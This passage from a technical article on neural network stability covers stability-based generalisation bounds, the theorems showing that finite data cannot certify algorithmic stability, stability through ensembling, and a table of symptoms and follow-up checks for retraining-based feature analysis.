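Stability can still explain why some models that fit their training data perfectly also perform well on new data. *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks* (2026) cites analyses in which the stability of gradient descent makes the error on new data fall quickly as the training set grows. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) looks for conditions under which deep networks are stable when they fit the data with the smallest possible weights. These results depend on their conditions, so they don't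 prove that a large certificate means poor generalisation or that a small one means good generalisation.

### Bounds that work only for short training

Bounds based on the number of training steps have a different weakness, which is that they can grow too large to be useful. If the step size is a constant $\alpha$ and each step uses one example, the bound by Hardt and colleagues is $2L^2\alpha E$ after $E$ passes through the data. With $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the bound grows from 0.02 after one pass to 2 after 100, and a bound of 2 is uninformative for a loss between 0 and 1.

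Such a bound is the same for true labels and random ones, so it is informative only when training is too short to memorise the random ones (see the first section). Chatterjee and Zielinski add that the argument behind the bound depends on training rarely using the altered example. The bound therefore does not cover training that uses every example at every step, although networks trained that way also generalise.

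Short training can also spoil the retraining test. If we train every network for only a few passes over the data to save money, the memorising features may never form, and whatever we find will look stable. Putting a network trained on random labels through the same procedure would reveal the problem, because its features would look stable too.

### Why retraining cannot certify stability

Suppose we avoid all these mistakes and find no instability. We might hope to conclude that the training procedure is stable, but Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, prove that limited data rarely allow this. They treat the procedure as a black box, which we can run on any data we like but whose code we can't analyse. They call it $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-stable if

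$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat f_n(X)-\hat f_{n-1}(X)|>\varepsilon\,\big]\le\delta,$$

where $\hat f_n$ is the model trained on $n$ examples, $\hat f_{n-1}$ is the model trained without one of them, and $X$ is a new input. A valid test may wrongly certify an unstable procedure with a probability of at most $\alpha$, whatever the procedure and the data source. Its power is the probability that it certifies a procedure that really is stable. If we have $N$ labelled examples and plenty of unlabelled ones, the power is at most

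$$\alpha\left(\frac{1-\delta^*}{1-\delta}\right)^{N/n},$$

where $\delta^*$ is the true probability of a change larger than $\varepsilon$. The table gives this limit for $\alpha=\delta=0.1$ and a procedure that never changes by more than $\varepsilon$, the easiest case to certify.

| Labelled data, in full training sets ($N/n$) | Highest possible power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 29% |
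| 20 | 82% |
| 22 | 100% |

The best possible test is hardly better than certifying procedures at random if it has only as much data as one training run uses. For a training set of 50,000 pictures, we would need about 1.1 million pictures to remove this limit.

The data in hand can't rule out a rare trigger. A procedure could behave exactly like a stable one unless a full-size training set contains one particular picture, in which case its predictions would be nonsense. If the data source produces this picture about once in 475,000 examples, roughly 10% of training sets of 50,000 will contain it, which is enough to make the procedure unstable.

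In the other 90% of cases, our data don't contain the trigger, and every run we try gives the same result for both procedures. A test that certifies the stable procedure with probability $p$ therefore certifies the unstable one with probability at least $0.9p$. A valid test must keep this below 0.1, so $p$ can't exceed about 0.11.

Resampling the same data doesn't help, because none of the resampled sets contains the trigger. Kim and Barber also prove that inspecting the finished models, or knowing that they are all linear, makes almost no difference, because the uncertainty is about the procedure that produced them. Their theorem is about predictions, but the imagined procedure could ruin hidden features just as easily. I therefore expect a similar limit for feature stability, though the paper doesn't prove one.

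*Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?* (Luo and Barber, 2024) extends the result to data with finitely many possible values and to limited computing budgets. The budget limits the test's power in the same form, with the number of full-size training runs as the exponent, so ten runs allow a power of at most 29% even with unlimited data. A small image network can easily be trained 22 times, so the main obstacle is the shortage of data. The alternative to more data is to search nearly every possible input, but even for images as small as CIFAR-10's, there are more than $10^{7000}$ possibilities.

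These theorems limit only our ability to certify stability. We can still show that a feature depends on a particular photograph.

Certifying stability requires an assumption that rules out rare triggers. We could assume that unseen examples affect training about as much as those we have seen, which would make the influences we measured a fair sample. Knowing how the training procedure works also helps. Mathematicians have proved stability for simple methods such as ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights. For deep networks, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker note that computing uniform stability is usually intractable, so existing bounds rely on known properties of the algorithm and the loss. Luo and Barber suggest studying cases where we know part of the procedure, such as a simple regression on features from a complex network.

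Kim and Barber propose testing whether the result would change if we added one new example to the data we already have, rather than asking about every training set we might have drawn. This narrower question is closer to what we want to know about a particular network. They think it may be easier to test, but leave that open.

Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, instead make a procedure stable by averaging many models trained on altered data. If we average a prediction between 0 and 1 over models trained on all 70% subsets of 50,000 examples, deleting one example changes the average by at most 0.0034, in root-mean-square terms over the choice of example. The prediction for the deleted example can still change a great deal, so the average may still memorise. The guarantee also covers only the averaged output, not the features of any one network.

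### Symptoms and next checks

The table also includes two problems from earlier sections: memorised rare cases can be useful, and CFS can give different results for equivalent circuits.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The feature reappears in every run, but the network fails in new conditions | Shortcut feature | Remove or rebalance the group or source behind it, with a random removal as control; test on data from a new source |
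| The feature responds to a few very similar examples but survives the removal of any one | Near-duplicates | Remove all of them together; compare subset runs that contain none of them with the rest |
| The feature is missing from other runs, including repeats on the original data, but outputs agree | Different internals for the same solution | Compare outputs on shared, removed and new inputs; don't assume the feature exists outside this run |
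| The feature disappears only when certain examples are missing, and the predictions for them change | Memorisation of noise or of a useful rare case | Inspect the examples; test new cases of the same kind |
| Every feature looks stable, even in a random-label network | Runs too short, frozen layers, or no comparison on the removed examples | Retrain every layer for the full length; score the removed examples separately |
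| A worst-case stability bound is large, but error on new data is low | A loose bound, or noise fitted without much harm | Measure the change in loss on removed examples; compare the error with the noise in the labels |
| CFS and retraining disagree | Circuit layout, or answers stored in common signals | Rely on retraining; compare only circuits built in the same way |
| No run shows any instability | A stable feature, or too little data to reveal a rare dependence | Report which changes were tested; repeat with fresh data if possible |
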